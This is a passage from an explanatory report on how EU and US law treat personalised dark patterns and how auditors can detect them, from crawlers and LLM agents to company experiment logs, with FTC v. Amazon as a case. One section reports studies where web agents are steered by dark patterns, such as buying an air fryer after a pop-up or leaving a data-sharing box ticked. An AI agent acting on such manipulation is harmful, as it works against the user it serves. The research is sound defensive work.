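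The Commission also exempts behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A chatbot that once invents a deadline could qualify, but a selection system that keeps showing the guilt page because it stops people cancelling should not, since that effect is not incidental. Distinguishing the two cases requires the company's records.

Lechevalier (2024), in *Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns*, describes European law as relatively precise and American lawmakers as more restrained. But the two treat intent similarly. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. California's privacy regulations are more explicit about intent than most European law, treating it as one factor in deciding whether an interface is a dark pattern. A company that knows its interface impairs users' choices and leaves it in place may be liable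 even if it never intended the effect, and deliberate ignorance also counts against it. These rules cover only privacy choices, such as opting out of the sale of personal data, but they would suit learned systems well.

Intent can still affect the penalty. Under the AI Act, for example, authorities consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent when they set a fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A company whose algorithm chose a manipulative design without its managers intending it may therefore pay less than one whose managers chose the same design deliberately.

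### The thresholds that remain

When intent is not considered, the effect matters more. EU consumer law requires a material distortion, meaning that the practice appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A court needs proof only that this is likely, not that it has happened to anyone.

Deciding whose behaviour to consider is difficult. The UCPD's usual benchmark is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the CJEU ruled that such a person can still have cognitive biases. But in the earlier example, the guilt page triples retention among hesitant subscribers, while its small effect across all leavers could be mistaken for ordinary persuasion.

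If a practice targets a group, the benchmark is the average member of that group. This should favour hesitant subscribers when a contextual bandit shows the page mostly to them. However, a court cannot choose the right benchmark until someone discovers who received the page. The Commission takes a similar approach to the AI Act and adds that authorities may look at specific individuals when manipulation is so closely tailored that an average is not useful.

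Significant harm is a much higher threshold, and only the AI Act's ban requires it. The Commission's considerations include severity, duration, reversibility, the number of people affected and their vulnerability, but it insists that the effect on each individual must be material and significant. Suppose each of the 40 extra subscribers kept by the guilt page pays €10 a month for another six months. Each loses €60, which is unlikely to be enough. If a million people a year try to cancel, the company takes €2.4 million from 40,000 of them, but the individual loss is still €60. The FTC's standard for unfairness is easier to meet in this case, because a small injury to many people can count as substantial.

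A betting system might cross the AI Act's threshold, since a customer can lose far more than €60 in a night and the Commission's examples of harm include addiction-like behaviour. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerability, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that this ban covers only vulnerability resulting from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Being tired or having just lost a bet is not on that list, though being in poverty may be. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives that date as the formal start of enforcement for both bans, 18 months after they began to apply.

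Article 25 of the DSA has no harm threshold, but its scope is narrow. It applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks that carry other people's content, so it does not cover a company that sells its own streaming subscriptions. It also excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers. Since the UCPD covers most dealings between businesses and consumers, Article 25 would rarely apply if this exclusion were read broadly. Albert and colleagues find the relationship between the two laws unclear and warn that this could weaken enforcement.

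Leiser and Santos object instead that the idea of a "user interface" is too narrow to capture manipulation in the system behind it. Regulators have tended to pursue manipulation in the interface itself, but Article 25 also prohibits *operating* an interface manipulatively, and choosing who sees which page is arguably part of operating it.

### What one subscriber would have to prove

Suppose a subscriber tries to cancel a service. She gets a page listing everything she will lose, with a faint cancel link at the bottom, and gives up. She later learns that a friend cancelled the same service with one click on a plain page, and she suspects that the company targeted her with the longer one.

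She has her bank statements, perhaps a screenshot, and her own testimony that she meant to leave. The company has the list of pages, the policy, its estimates of how well each page would work on her, and the results of any experiments. If a randomised test found that the page tripled retention among people like her, that result would be strong evidence of a material distortion, but she is unlikely to know that the test exists.

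How much a user has to prove depends on the remedy she wants. Before ordering the company to stop using the page, a court needs evidence that the page is likely to distort the decisions of the people it reaches. To get her money back, she generally has to show that the page caused her own loss, which means persuading a court that she would have cancelled if the page had been plain. A court can decide this on probabilities, but her best evidence is then the company's figures for similar customers.

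EU consumers ordinarily bear this burden, which is why Albert and colleagues want to reverse it. Factual claims are an exception. Courts and authorities can require a business to back up a statement such as "only two rooms left", and can treat it as false if the business does not. The guilt page may contain no false statement, so the exception wouldn't help her.

### Asking the company for an explanation

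Her next step could be to use Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to the data a company holds about them and, for certain automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated check found her creditworthiness insufficient. An Austrian court had already held that Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was inadequate, but it was unclear what an adequate one would contain.

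The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may. For the subscriber, one sentence could do this: "You saw this page because you had opened the cancellation page twice before, and otherwise you would have seen the plain one." The company could work this out by running the policy on altered inputs. The answer would confirm that it had targeted her with the page, though she would still have to argue that the page was manipulative.

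A company can't refuse disclosure simply by calling the policy a trade secret. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, it must give the supposedly secret information to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses the claim. The subscriber may still never see the information.

The ruling is less useful as a quick remedy. The Vienna court referred its questions to the CJEU in February 2022, according to the judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, and the answer took three years. In that time, a selection system might have replaced its policy hundreds of times.

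### Why a page rarely counts as a significant decision

The main obstacle is that this right to an explanation is tied to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that produce legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect the person, as quoted in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*. The choice of a cancellation page is automated, and after the SCHUFA ruling it could well count as a decision. But it has no legal effect, since the subscriber keeps her right to cancel, and the company will argue that an extra page and a faint link are too minor an inconvenience to affect her significantly.

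This case differs from the Austrian one because the system makes a contract harder to leave, whereas the automated assessment in Austria shut a customer out of one. The subscriber here could also, in principle, have scrolled down and clicked. The amount of money doesn't distinguish the cases, since both contracts cost €10 a month.

Some pages may still qualify. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities concluded that targeted advertising usually has no significant effect, but can have one if the advertiser uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who repeatedly sees advertisements for high-interest loans and ends up deeper in debt. The free bet offered after heavy losses closely resembles this example, but the guilt page has little in common with it. The Future of Privacy Forum considers "significant effect" in Article 22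 a broader notion than "significant harm" in the AI Act, so a page that doesn't meet the Article 22 test will rarely meet the AI Act's.

The rule is also circular. To show that the page significantly affected her, the subscriber may need evidence that the company chose it for her weakness and that it works on people like her, which are the facts she wanted from the explanation.

She still has some rights if Article 22 does not apply. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include any score or label the company has attached to her, such as "likely to stay if reminded of benefits". That would be strong evidence of targeting, but she can't obtain other customers' records to compare with her own. If the page is direct marketing, as a personalised discount offer probably is, she can also object to the profiling behind it, and the company must then stop that profiling. Her objection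 may prevent similar pages in future, but it won't establish what this one did.

In March 2026 the CJEU ruled again on access requests in *Brillen Rottler*, a German case. Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of European Union issued judgment* describes the ruling as clarifying when such requests are abusive and when people can claim compensation. The ruling matters to anyone who files requests mainly to build a case. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* remains the main authority on explanations, because the dispute in *Brillen Rottler* was not about how much a company must explain or whether choosing an interface is a significant decision.

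### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer of a high-risk system what role the system played in a decision about her and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

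On paper, this right under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems in July 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general starting date did not change. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For the listed uses that Article 86 depends on, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a company can plausibly argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

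The delay makes little difference to the subscriber, because choosing a cancellation page is not on the list of high-risk uses. The list includes recruitment, education and credit scoring. It also includes emotion recognition, so a service might be covered if it read customers' feelings from their faces or voices before choosing a page, but it would not be if it relied on clicks and login times.

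### Getting someone else to obtain the evidence

A subscriber who can't get the evidence herself can complain to an authority that can demand documents she can't. Anyone can report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the national market surveillance authority without first proving harm, and consumer and data protection authorities also take complaints. But these authorities decide whether to investigate, and one screenshot of a page that looks lawful gives them little reason to choose her case over a fake countdown timer that thousands of people have reported.

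Consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of many people under the EU's rules on representative actions. If an organisation presents the evidence reasonably available to it and shows that the company holds more, the court can order the company to disclose it. Screenshots from the subscriber, her friend and a few dozen others might be enough to allow such an order.

In the United States, individuals cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, but they can sue under many state consumer laws. If their complaint is specific enough to survive a motion to dismiss, they can demand internal documents through discovery, which might turn up the experiment log. However, many subscription contracts require private arbitration instead of a lawsuit.

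In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have eased the burden of proof for people harmed by AI by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, let courts order disclosure and presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The rules cover injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. They do not cover purely financial losses, so they would not help a subscriber recover six months of unwanted fees.

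## What can auditors find out from outside?

A consumer group that takes up the subscriber's case has no right to see the company's experiment log. Apart from the data that some large platforms must share with researchers, it can only study what the service shows to people or to software that imitates them. It is hard for an auditor to cover thousands of sites while carefully controlling who appears to be visiting each one.

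### Crawling thousands of shops

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), the best-known survey of many sites, Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program that imitates a shopper. It finds product pages, adds an item to the basket and goes to the checkout, saving text along the way. Other software groups similar texts, such as different versions of "Only 3 left", and analysts read through the groups.

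"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of about 11,000 popular shopping sites (about 11%). On 183 sites, it found designs that it counted as deceptive because they created a false belief. One example is a "limited-time" discount that starts again when the page is reloaded. The paper also identified 22 outside companies that supply ready-made dark patterns. That could help a regulator, since action against one supplier might clean up many shops.

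The 11% figure is a minimum because the crawler read only text, and only on a sample of product pages, so it missed anything done with colour, size or layout. The European Commission's human mystery shoppers could notice such things, and they found dark patterns on 97% of popular sites and apps.

Learned systems are harder to audit with a crawler because it has no purchase history, so it may miss designs that the system chooses for returning customers. A crawler that only goes through the shopping process also never reaches a cancellation page.

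### Software that recognises dark patterns

Reading the results of a crawl takes a lot of work, so researchers have trained software to detect dark patterns in them. A detector's precision is the share of the items it flags that really are dark patterns, and its recall is the share of all the dark patterns present that it flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

Yada, Matsumoto and colleagues (2024), in *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?*, trained language models on 2,356 short texts, half of them dark patterns based on Mathur's crawl. The best model classified 96.9% correctly. But on a real site, far fewer than half of the texts are likely to be manipulative. The reported precision and recall imply that the model wrongly flags about 1.9% of texts that aren't dark patterns. If one text in a hundred is a dark pattern, about two-thirds of the texts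 it flags will be false positives.

The words that most influenced the model included "only", "limited" and "sold", which also appear in true statements. A detector cannot determine from the words "only two left" how many items are in the warehouse.

Detectors that analyze a page as an image have been less accurate. Yada and colleagues cite a 2023 system, AidUI, with an F1 score of 65%. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) gave a small model both the screenshot and the page's code. They had a larger model insert known faults into about 10,000 generated pages and check that each fault was visible. Training on these pages raised the small model's F1 score from 36% to 84% across 19 kinds of fault, five of which were dark patterns.

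The score was at least 95% for confirmshaming, hidden costs, trick questions and missing cancellation controls, but only 55% for misdirection, such as a bright "Subscribe" button beside a nearly invisible "No thanks". Misdirection is harder to detect because the model has to compare two parts of the page, and the screenshots were small. The faint cancel link on our subscriber's page is also misdirection. Nobody checked the labels by hand or tested the model on real websites, so it could perform quite differently there.

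*When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) describes a detector for cookie banners that was right 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the pattern, on 500 real websites that a researcher had labelled by hand. The team then ran it on 14,000 sites. Cookie banners are a relatively easy case, though, because they usually appear as soon as a visitor arrives.

Pandey reports that a more general detector has 91% precision and 88% recall, and takes 2.4 seconds per page. It wrongly flagged pushy but legitimate pop-ups. It missed patterns that appeared only after several clicks, and because it followed a fixed route through a site, it could not cover processes that vary at random or require payment. A personalised cancellation page can have all of these features.

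### Language-model agents as auditors

An agent, here a language model that operates a web browser, can read an unfamiliar page and decide what to click next. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, from March 2026, tested whether this ability makes an agent useful for auditing long processes. California gives people the right to see the data a company holds on them, and the agent had to find out how to request that data on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information.

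For comparison, a person in California went through the process on 100 of the sites, stopping just before sending each request. Two researchers then looked for dark patterns in the recordings. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.52 on the first 20 sites and, after they discussed their differences, 0.74 on the next 20. One of them then labelled the other 60 alone. An answer from the agent therefore counts as "correct" if it matches the judgement of people who did not always agree with each other.

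The agent ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. It had to report whether each of eight dark patterns was present and give its evidence. The researchers tried four sets of instructions, each adding to the one before.

| Instructions | Correct answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions | 70.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Plus the role of an auditor | 63.6% | 49.9% | 73.3% |
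| Plus worked examples | 83.5% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.4% |

Telling the agent that it was an auditor made it raise more alarms, about half of them false. The worked examples helped most. Step-by-step reasoning brought a further gain, but this could be due to chance. The researchers based many of the examples on the same 100 sites they used for testing, so the agent may do worse on other sites.

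The model did best when all the evidence was on one screen. It judged needless extra steps correctly on 96.6% of sites and found every case in which something flashier drew attention away from what the user needed. It was worse at comparing pages, catching 71% of cases where a site gave conflicting instructions and only 40.5% of those where information was hidden. The researchers suspect that it loses track of earlier pages. That would be a serious handicap in auditing a cancellation process where each page looks acceptable on its own.

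These figures also leave out the sites where the agent did not finish. The agent reported finishing on 95% of the 100 sites, but by a stricter check it finished on 87% of them and on 79% of the remaining 356. Technical faults such as crashes and time-outs caused about a quarter of the failures, and security checks such as CAPTCHAs caused another quarter. The researchers chose not to disguise the agent to get past those checks. In most of the other failures, the agent could not find the request form or did not get it to show all its fields.

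If the sites where the agent did not finish were like the others, it would catch about 65% of the dark patterns on the 100 sites (0.87 × 0.744). But the unfinished sites may well have had more dark patterns, since some may have hidden the request form. When the agent could not find a way to make the request, the researchers recorded a failure rather than a dark pattern.

Still, the audit cost only about $0.52 per site. The researchers recommend using agents to pick out suspicious sites and leaving borderline cases to people, which seems sensible for a regulator that cannot check hundreds of sites by hand. But the agent went to each broker as a single visitor, so the audit could not have revealed whether someone else would have got an easier form.

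### Agents fall for dark patterns too

In *DECEPTICON*, agents carried out 700 ordinary tasks, such as buying flowers, on pages with an avoidable dark pattern. Depending on the agent, the pattern worked in 60% to 79% of tasks on generated pages and in 55% to 71% of tasks on copies of real ones. The rates for people were 31% and 33%, respectively. On generated pages without the pattern, the agents completed nearly every task and never did what the pattern was meant to make them do, so the tasks were not too hard.

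In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a lower average susceptibility of 41% on four websites they had built. The six agents ranged from 12% to 72%. The least susceptible agents were also among the worst at their tasks, and they sometimes got stuck or gave up before reaching the dark pattern.

*DECEPTICON* concludes that more capable models are easier to manipulate. Between the smallest and largest versions of one model, the rate at which dark patterns worked rose from 38.5% to 73.7%, but the share of tasks completed also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%. This may partly explain the result, since a model that gets further through a website has more chances to be fooled. There were also signs of a real weakness. Given more time to reason, one model closed a pop-up urging it to buy a particular air fryer, then recalled the pop-up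 as a possible clue that the product was worthwhile, and bought it.

All of these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and researchers have since tried training agents to resist, as in *Don't Click That* (2026). The rates for current agents may be quite different.

An agent that falls for dark patterns while shopping might still be good at finding them in an audit, because recognising a dark pattern and resisting it are different skills. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 16 dark patterns and read the reasons the agents gave for their actions. No agent acknowledged more than six of the patterns. The agents avoided many of the others by accident, for instance by taking the first reasonably priced item. Two agents noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing personal information but left it ticked.

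An auditor should therefore test directly whether an agent recognizes dark patterns. Guo and colleagues planted 123 of them on 55 live sites for the experiment described earlier. An auditor could plant patterns the same way and count how many the agent reports before relying on it elsewhere.

The agent's susceptibility still matters because it affects which pages the agent sees. If the agent accepts an offer to pause the subscription, it never reaches the pages that follow a refusal, so its report omits them. One remedy is to make the agent go back and try every button.

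Agents are also poor stand-ins for people in tests of how well a manipulative design works. In *DECEPTICON*, claims about what other customers were doing steered agents 60% to 94% of the time but people only 18% of the time. A company could fairly object to an audit that treated an agent's mistakes as evidence of harm to its customers.

A person watching the agent is only a partial safeguard. Tang and colleagues asked 22 people to do some tasks themselves and supervise recordings of an agent doing others. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 59% of the tasks they did themselves and 66% of those they supervised. The difference is small, but several participants said they had looked only at whatever the agent selected. A human reviewer should look at the complete saved pages as well as the agent's route through them.

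### Test accounts

To find out whether a service treats people differently, an auditor needs visitors who differ in a known way. The auditor can create them using the matched and randomly assigned test profiles described earlier.

Software can now run such accounts in large numbers, as Morosini and colleagues did on X. Social network accounts are free, but subscriptions are more expensive to test. If a service shows an obstructive page to 10% of one group and 20% of another, an auditor needs about 394 accounts in total to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At €10 per account for the first month, one comparison costs about €3,940.

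Auditors can easily give test accounts some traits. For example, they can have half of the accounts open the cancellation page twice before the test, or log in only at two in the morning. The late logins can stand in for a tired user because the selection system receives only the login time. Other traits, such as having paid for three years, are impractical to create.

### Data from real users

Real customers have the histories that test accounts lack. In a data donation, they might install a browser extension that saves the pages they see, or ask the company for their personal data and pass on a copy. The auditor then gets pages that the service chose for people using it normally, including people who really wanted to cancel.

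The drawback is that the auditor has to wait for the relevant situation to arise. Suppose 5,000 people donate their data and 2% of them try to cancel in a given month. If 2% of those 100 attempts lead to the obstructive page, the auditor can expect to see it twice that month.

Auditors also have difficulty telling why two donors received different pages. Older customers, for example, may have subscribed for longer, use different devices and log in at different hours, and any of these could be the reason. Donated pages can contain addresses, messages and payment details, so the auditor has to protect the donors' privacy, and people with the most to hide may not take part.

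### Volunteers who look at the same moment

An auditor can avoid the wait by asking volunteers to open the same page at the same time. The Instacart investigation, which Gardner and Gedye presented to a United Nations working group in February 2026, used this method to check grocery prices.

The organisers ran five tests. In four of them, volunteers joined an hour-long video call and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. They chose to collect the order or gave the store's address for delivery, so that their home addresses would not affect the prices. They left without buying anything. Even with live instructions, only 193 of the 437 people sent in evidence complete enough to use. Others chose the wrong size of cereal or the wrong branch, or could not get the app to work.

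Wells, Owens and colleagues (2025) found in the investigation's full report, also titled *Same Cart, Different Price*, that 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the lowest and highest prices differed by 13% on average. Shoppers fell into distinct groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for the whole basket. One Target store had seven groups. This resembles the way Expedia sorted its visitors, and nobody could find the pattern by looking at one basket. The results looked the same in the fifth test, when people shopped from the same conference room, so the volunteers' locations probably don't explain the price differences.

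The investigators then compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart. They found only small differences, which could have been due to chance. Instacart said it assigned shoppers to price tests at random and used no personal data to do so. Gardner and Gedye point out that patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary mention purchase history, age and income. The company replied that the patents use broad language to keep its options open.

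Random assignment is the simplest explanation for what the volunteers saw, but the tests could not confirm it. With 193 people spread over five tests, they could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups. The organisers asked about shopping history only in the two Target tests, and a pricing system could have used facts they never asked about.

This method could also work for interfaces. Hundreds of subscribers could open their cancellation pages at the same moment, take screenshots of each step and stop before the last one. Pages are harder to compare than prices, so the organisers would need a checklist of features, such as how many clicks it takes to cancel and whether the cancel link is visible without scrolling. They would also have to get it right the first time, because the system may record the visit and a volunteer who tries again might see a different version. People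 who open the page because a researcher told them to also may not resemble hesitant customers in the company's data.

Instacart's discounts would be a good place for auditors to start. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that retailers and food brands may still test promotions on shoppers. Presenting a discount involves interface design as well as price, and Instacart has said that brands may use behavioural data to decide who gets one.

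The investigation also led to demands for information that volunteers could not have obtained. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart about its business agreements with 14 retailers and brands.

### Which method answers which question?

| Method | Does a dark pattern exist? | Do users get different pages? | Does the policy target susceptible people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl with a detector | Yes, if a new visitor can see it and a person confirms it | Not from one visit per site | No |
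| Language-model agent | Yes, even in a long process, but it misses many | Only if it uses several accounts | Not by itself |
| Test accounts | Yes, if the accounts have the right traits | Yes, and they can show which trait matters | In part |
| Data donation | Yes, including on pages for long-standing customers | Yes, but seldom why | It can suggest so |
| Coordinated volunteers | Yes | Yes, at the same moment | It can suggest so |

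To show that a policy targets susceptible people, an auditor has to establish that a page goes more often to people with some trait and that it works better on them. For example, if a betting app offers a free bet after heavy losses, an auditor could have half of 394 accounts lose €50 each and compare how often each half gets the offer. This would show whether losing triggers the offer. The test would cost nearly €10,000, and each account would need a real person behind it because betting companies check their customers' identities.

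The auditor would then need a separate experiment to find out whether people who have just lost are more likely to accept a free bet and regret it. Willis objects that a laboratory may not reproduce their state of mind. Even if both experiments succeeded, the company could say that its system picks out its most active customers, who naturally lose more often. The auditor could check this with more test accounts, varying activity and losses separately, but could not learn from them what the system was rewarded for or how much the company already knew about the people who accepted.

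## What can an auditor learn with access to the company's records?

An inside audit uses the company's own records, models or staff, so it can start from facts the company already knows. A betting company, for example, knows what reward it gave its system and what data it holds on the customers who accept a free bet. An inside audit can also estimate how customers would have fared with a plainer design, which outsiders can hardly measure.

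### An inside audit, step by step

For a cancellation page, an auditor could work in this order:

1. List the versions the system can show. If it assembles pages from parts, the auditor needs the parts and the rules for combining them. If a language model writes the pages, the auditor needs its instructions and a large sample of what it wrote.
2. Read the reward and any limits on it, such as banned combinations or a penalty for complaints. This means reading the code, since a presentation that gives the goal as "customer satisfaction" may not match it.
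3. Obtain the experiment log. Each row should contain what the system knew about the visitor, the version it showed and the probability with which it chose that version.
4. Check who received which version. An outsider needs about 149 test accounts to find a page that goes to 2% of users, but anyone with the log can simply count.
5. Measure outcomes that the company did not optimise, such as refunds, repeat attempts to cancel, complaints and later regret.
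6. Compare those outcomes with the outcomes of a group that always gets a plain page.

A company that runs such a system will have most of what the first four steps require, at least for a while. The fifth step usually requires combining the log with billing and customer service records. The sixth step is impossible unless the company kept a comparison group, or at least showed the plain page to some visitors of every kind.

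The auditor should also check whether the log is accurate and complete. If it records a 90% chance of seeing the guilt page for each of 200 visitors, about 180 of them should have seen it, give or take about eight. If only 150 did, either the probabilities are wrong or rows are missing. The auditor can also visit the page from outside with test accounts and then look for those visits in the log.

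### Estimating harm from the log

The log describes what happened under the policy the company ran. To estimate how much harm another policy would have done to the same visitors, the auditor can use the inverse-propensity estimate:

V(π) = (1/*n*) Σ [π(*a* | *x*) / μ(*a* | *x*)] · *y*

Here μ is the policy that produced the log, π is the policy the auditor wants to assess, *n* is the number of visits and *y* is a measure of harm after each visit. Dividing by μ gives more weight to versions the system seldom showed. If a visitor had a 10% chance of getting the plain page and got it, that visit counts ten times, because about nine similar visitors got something else.

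Take the earlier cancellation example, with 200 hesitant subscribers and 800 others. Suppose the system shows the guilt page to 90% of the hesitant and, because it is still experimenting, to 10% of the rest. Let *y* be 1 if someone stays, keeps paying and doesn't use the service for the next 90 days. These numbers are invented:

| Visitors | Page | Probability | Visits | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
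| Hesitant | Guilt | 0.9 | 180 | 36 |
| Hesitant | Plain | 0.1 | 20 | 1 |
| Others | Guilt | 0.1 | 80 | 4 |
| Others | Plain | 0.9 | 720 | 36 |

In total, 77 people came to harm, or 7.7%. To assess a policy of showing everyone the plain page, the auditor sets π to 1 for that page and 0 for the guilt page, so only the two plain rows count:

(1/0.1 + 36/0.9) / 1,000 = (10 + 40) / 1,000 = 5.0%

The company's policy therefore harmed about 27 more people in every 1,000 than the plain page would have. By the same calculation, 8.0% of people would have come to harm if everyone had seen the guilt page. Simply comparing harm rates between the two pages would have been misleading. The rate among people who saw the guilt page was as high as 15.4% (40 of 260) because the system showed the page mainly to the people it harms most.

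The 5.0% figure is unreliable because it depends on one hesitant person who saw the plain page and counts ten times. Without her it would be 4.0%, and with one more like her it would be 6.0%. A log of a million visits would largely solve this problem, but not if the company had not recorded the probabilities.

If the records omit the system's probabilities of showing each page, an auditor can try to estimate them from how often each page appeared, but this goes wrong when the system keeps learning and the probabilities change. Suppose 1,000 hesitant visitors come in each of two weeks. In the first week, the system shows 500 of them the plain page, and 10 of those are harmed. The second week follows a holiday promotion, so more of the visitors barely use the service. The system now shows the plain page to only 100, and 12 of those are harmed. Using the correct probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1,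 the estimated harm rate if all the visitors saw the plain page is (10/0.5 + 12/0.1) / 2,000 = 7%. An auditor who knows only that 600 of the 2,000 saw the plain page would use 0.3 for both weeks and get 3.7%.

The method also fails if the system never showed a version to some group, and this failure can't be detected from the formula's result. If no hesitant visitor in the table had seen the plain page, the estimate for that page would have been 4.0%, as if hesitant visitors could not be harmed. Such gaps tend to develop as a system learns, because every visit to a lower-earning page costs the company money.

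The company can fix this by reserving the plain page for a random 5% of subscribers. In the original example, targeting the guilt page kept 40 extra people per 1,000, so the company would lose about two subscribers per 1,000 by doing this. It should randomize by person rather than by visit, because someone who fails to cancel may come back and would otherwise see both pages.

### What Amazon's records revealed

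*FTC v. Amazon* is the best-documented example of what internal records can reveal about manipulative design. People rather than a learned system designed the pages, and the FTC blamed executives for them. But Amazon tested the pages, measured the results and recorded why it kept some and dropped others.

The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) alleges that cancelling Prime, Amazon's subscription service, took at least six clicks on a computer and led customers through three pages of reminders, offers and warnings. The last page had five options, only one of which ended the membership at once. Amazon called the process Iliad, after Homer's long poem, and according to the FTC measured its success by the number of cancellations it prevented. The case settled before a jury could rule on most of the allegations. If an auditor found a measure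 like this in a learned system's code, it would be the reward the system was trained to maximize.

The complaint also describes tests of clearer sign-up pages. In 2018 a team tried them on a small share of American customers, replacing a button that read "Get FREE two-day shipping" with "Start your 30-day FREE trial". Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division dropped the changes. The next year an executive told the division to improve the pages, but only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon introduced clearer pages, then reversed the changes when it became clear that Prime would miss its financial goals.

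A bandit algorithm rewarded for sign-ups would also have dropped the clearer pages, but no meeting or memo would have recorded the decision. An investigator would have to find it in the log, where the share of visitors shown the clearer pages would gradually fall.

An auditor needs to read test results carefully, because a fall in sign-ups can be good for customers. According to one internal document, clearer pages would "right size" the membership to people who had meant to join. According to another, the company's experiments had used the existing confusing pages as their baseline. An auditor who used the same baseline would count as a loss every accidental sign-up that a clearer page prevented.

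Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted in his *Order* of 17 September 2025 that Amazon adapted the page offering Prime to each customer's past dealings with the company and the contents of their basket. The FTC also quotes a 2021 memo about possibly making cancellation simpler for some subscribers "while taking others through a longer path". A contextual bandit makes this kind of personalised choice at every visit.

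The judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. But even with all these records, he left it to a jury to decide the main questions of whether customers had given informed consent and whether cancelling was simple. The FTC had evidence that many people who started to cancel but didn't finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. Amazon had studies in which people easily found and completed the cancellation process, and others suggesting that the process was similar to competitors'.

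Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the FTC and Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, and admitted no wrongdoing. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that Amazon said it had already made the changes the settlement required, some of them years earlier.

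### Records that investigators did not get

The FTC opened its investigation in March 2021. The agency says about 500 employees might have had relevant information, and that Amazon proposed searching the files of eight. A year later, the FTC had fewer than 9,000 documents. It realised how much was missing after Business Insider published leaked material.

More evidence came out shortly before the trial. An earlier *Order* (2025), issued in July by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes how Amazon withheld documents as confidential legal advice, then withdrew 91% of those claims and handed over 69,909 documents. One employee, who was not a lawyer, had told another to mark anything about accidental sign-ups as privileged. An in-house lawyer had asked staff to delete a slide deck on the subject, although it contained no legal advice. The judge called Amazon's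 conduct "tantamount to bad faith". He had already given the FTC 90 more days to gather evidence, and the only further sanction he imposed was a reprimand.

An experiment log is harder for employees to hide in this way, because software writes it automatically and it doesn't look much like legal advice. But a company can still delete the log or never keep one, and an auditor of a learned system may have little other evidence. The FTC had emails because Amazon's staff argued about the pages, which staff can't do if they don't know what a system is showing people.

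### Internal research at Meta

Lawsuits over whether social media harms young people have revealed internal research at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *In US social media trial, Meta's internal records complicate its youth narrative* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that a former executive called the company a "black box" in testimony while jurors were seeing its internal documents.

Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen, is the disclosure closest to the last step of an inside audit. According to court filings reported in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. TechSpot reports that the company doubted the results because bad press about social media might have influenced the participants.

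That objection is reasonable, since people knew whether they had left Facebook. Meta could have tested it, for example by asking participants beforehand what they thought of social media and checking whether the sceptics accounted for the improvement. For an auditor of interfaces, the bigger limitation is that the experiment compared Facebook with no Facebook, so it can't separate the effect of a design such as autoplay from the effect of what people read there. Meta could measure autoplay's effect by turning it off for a random group of users.

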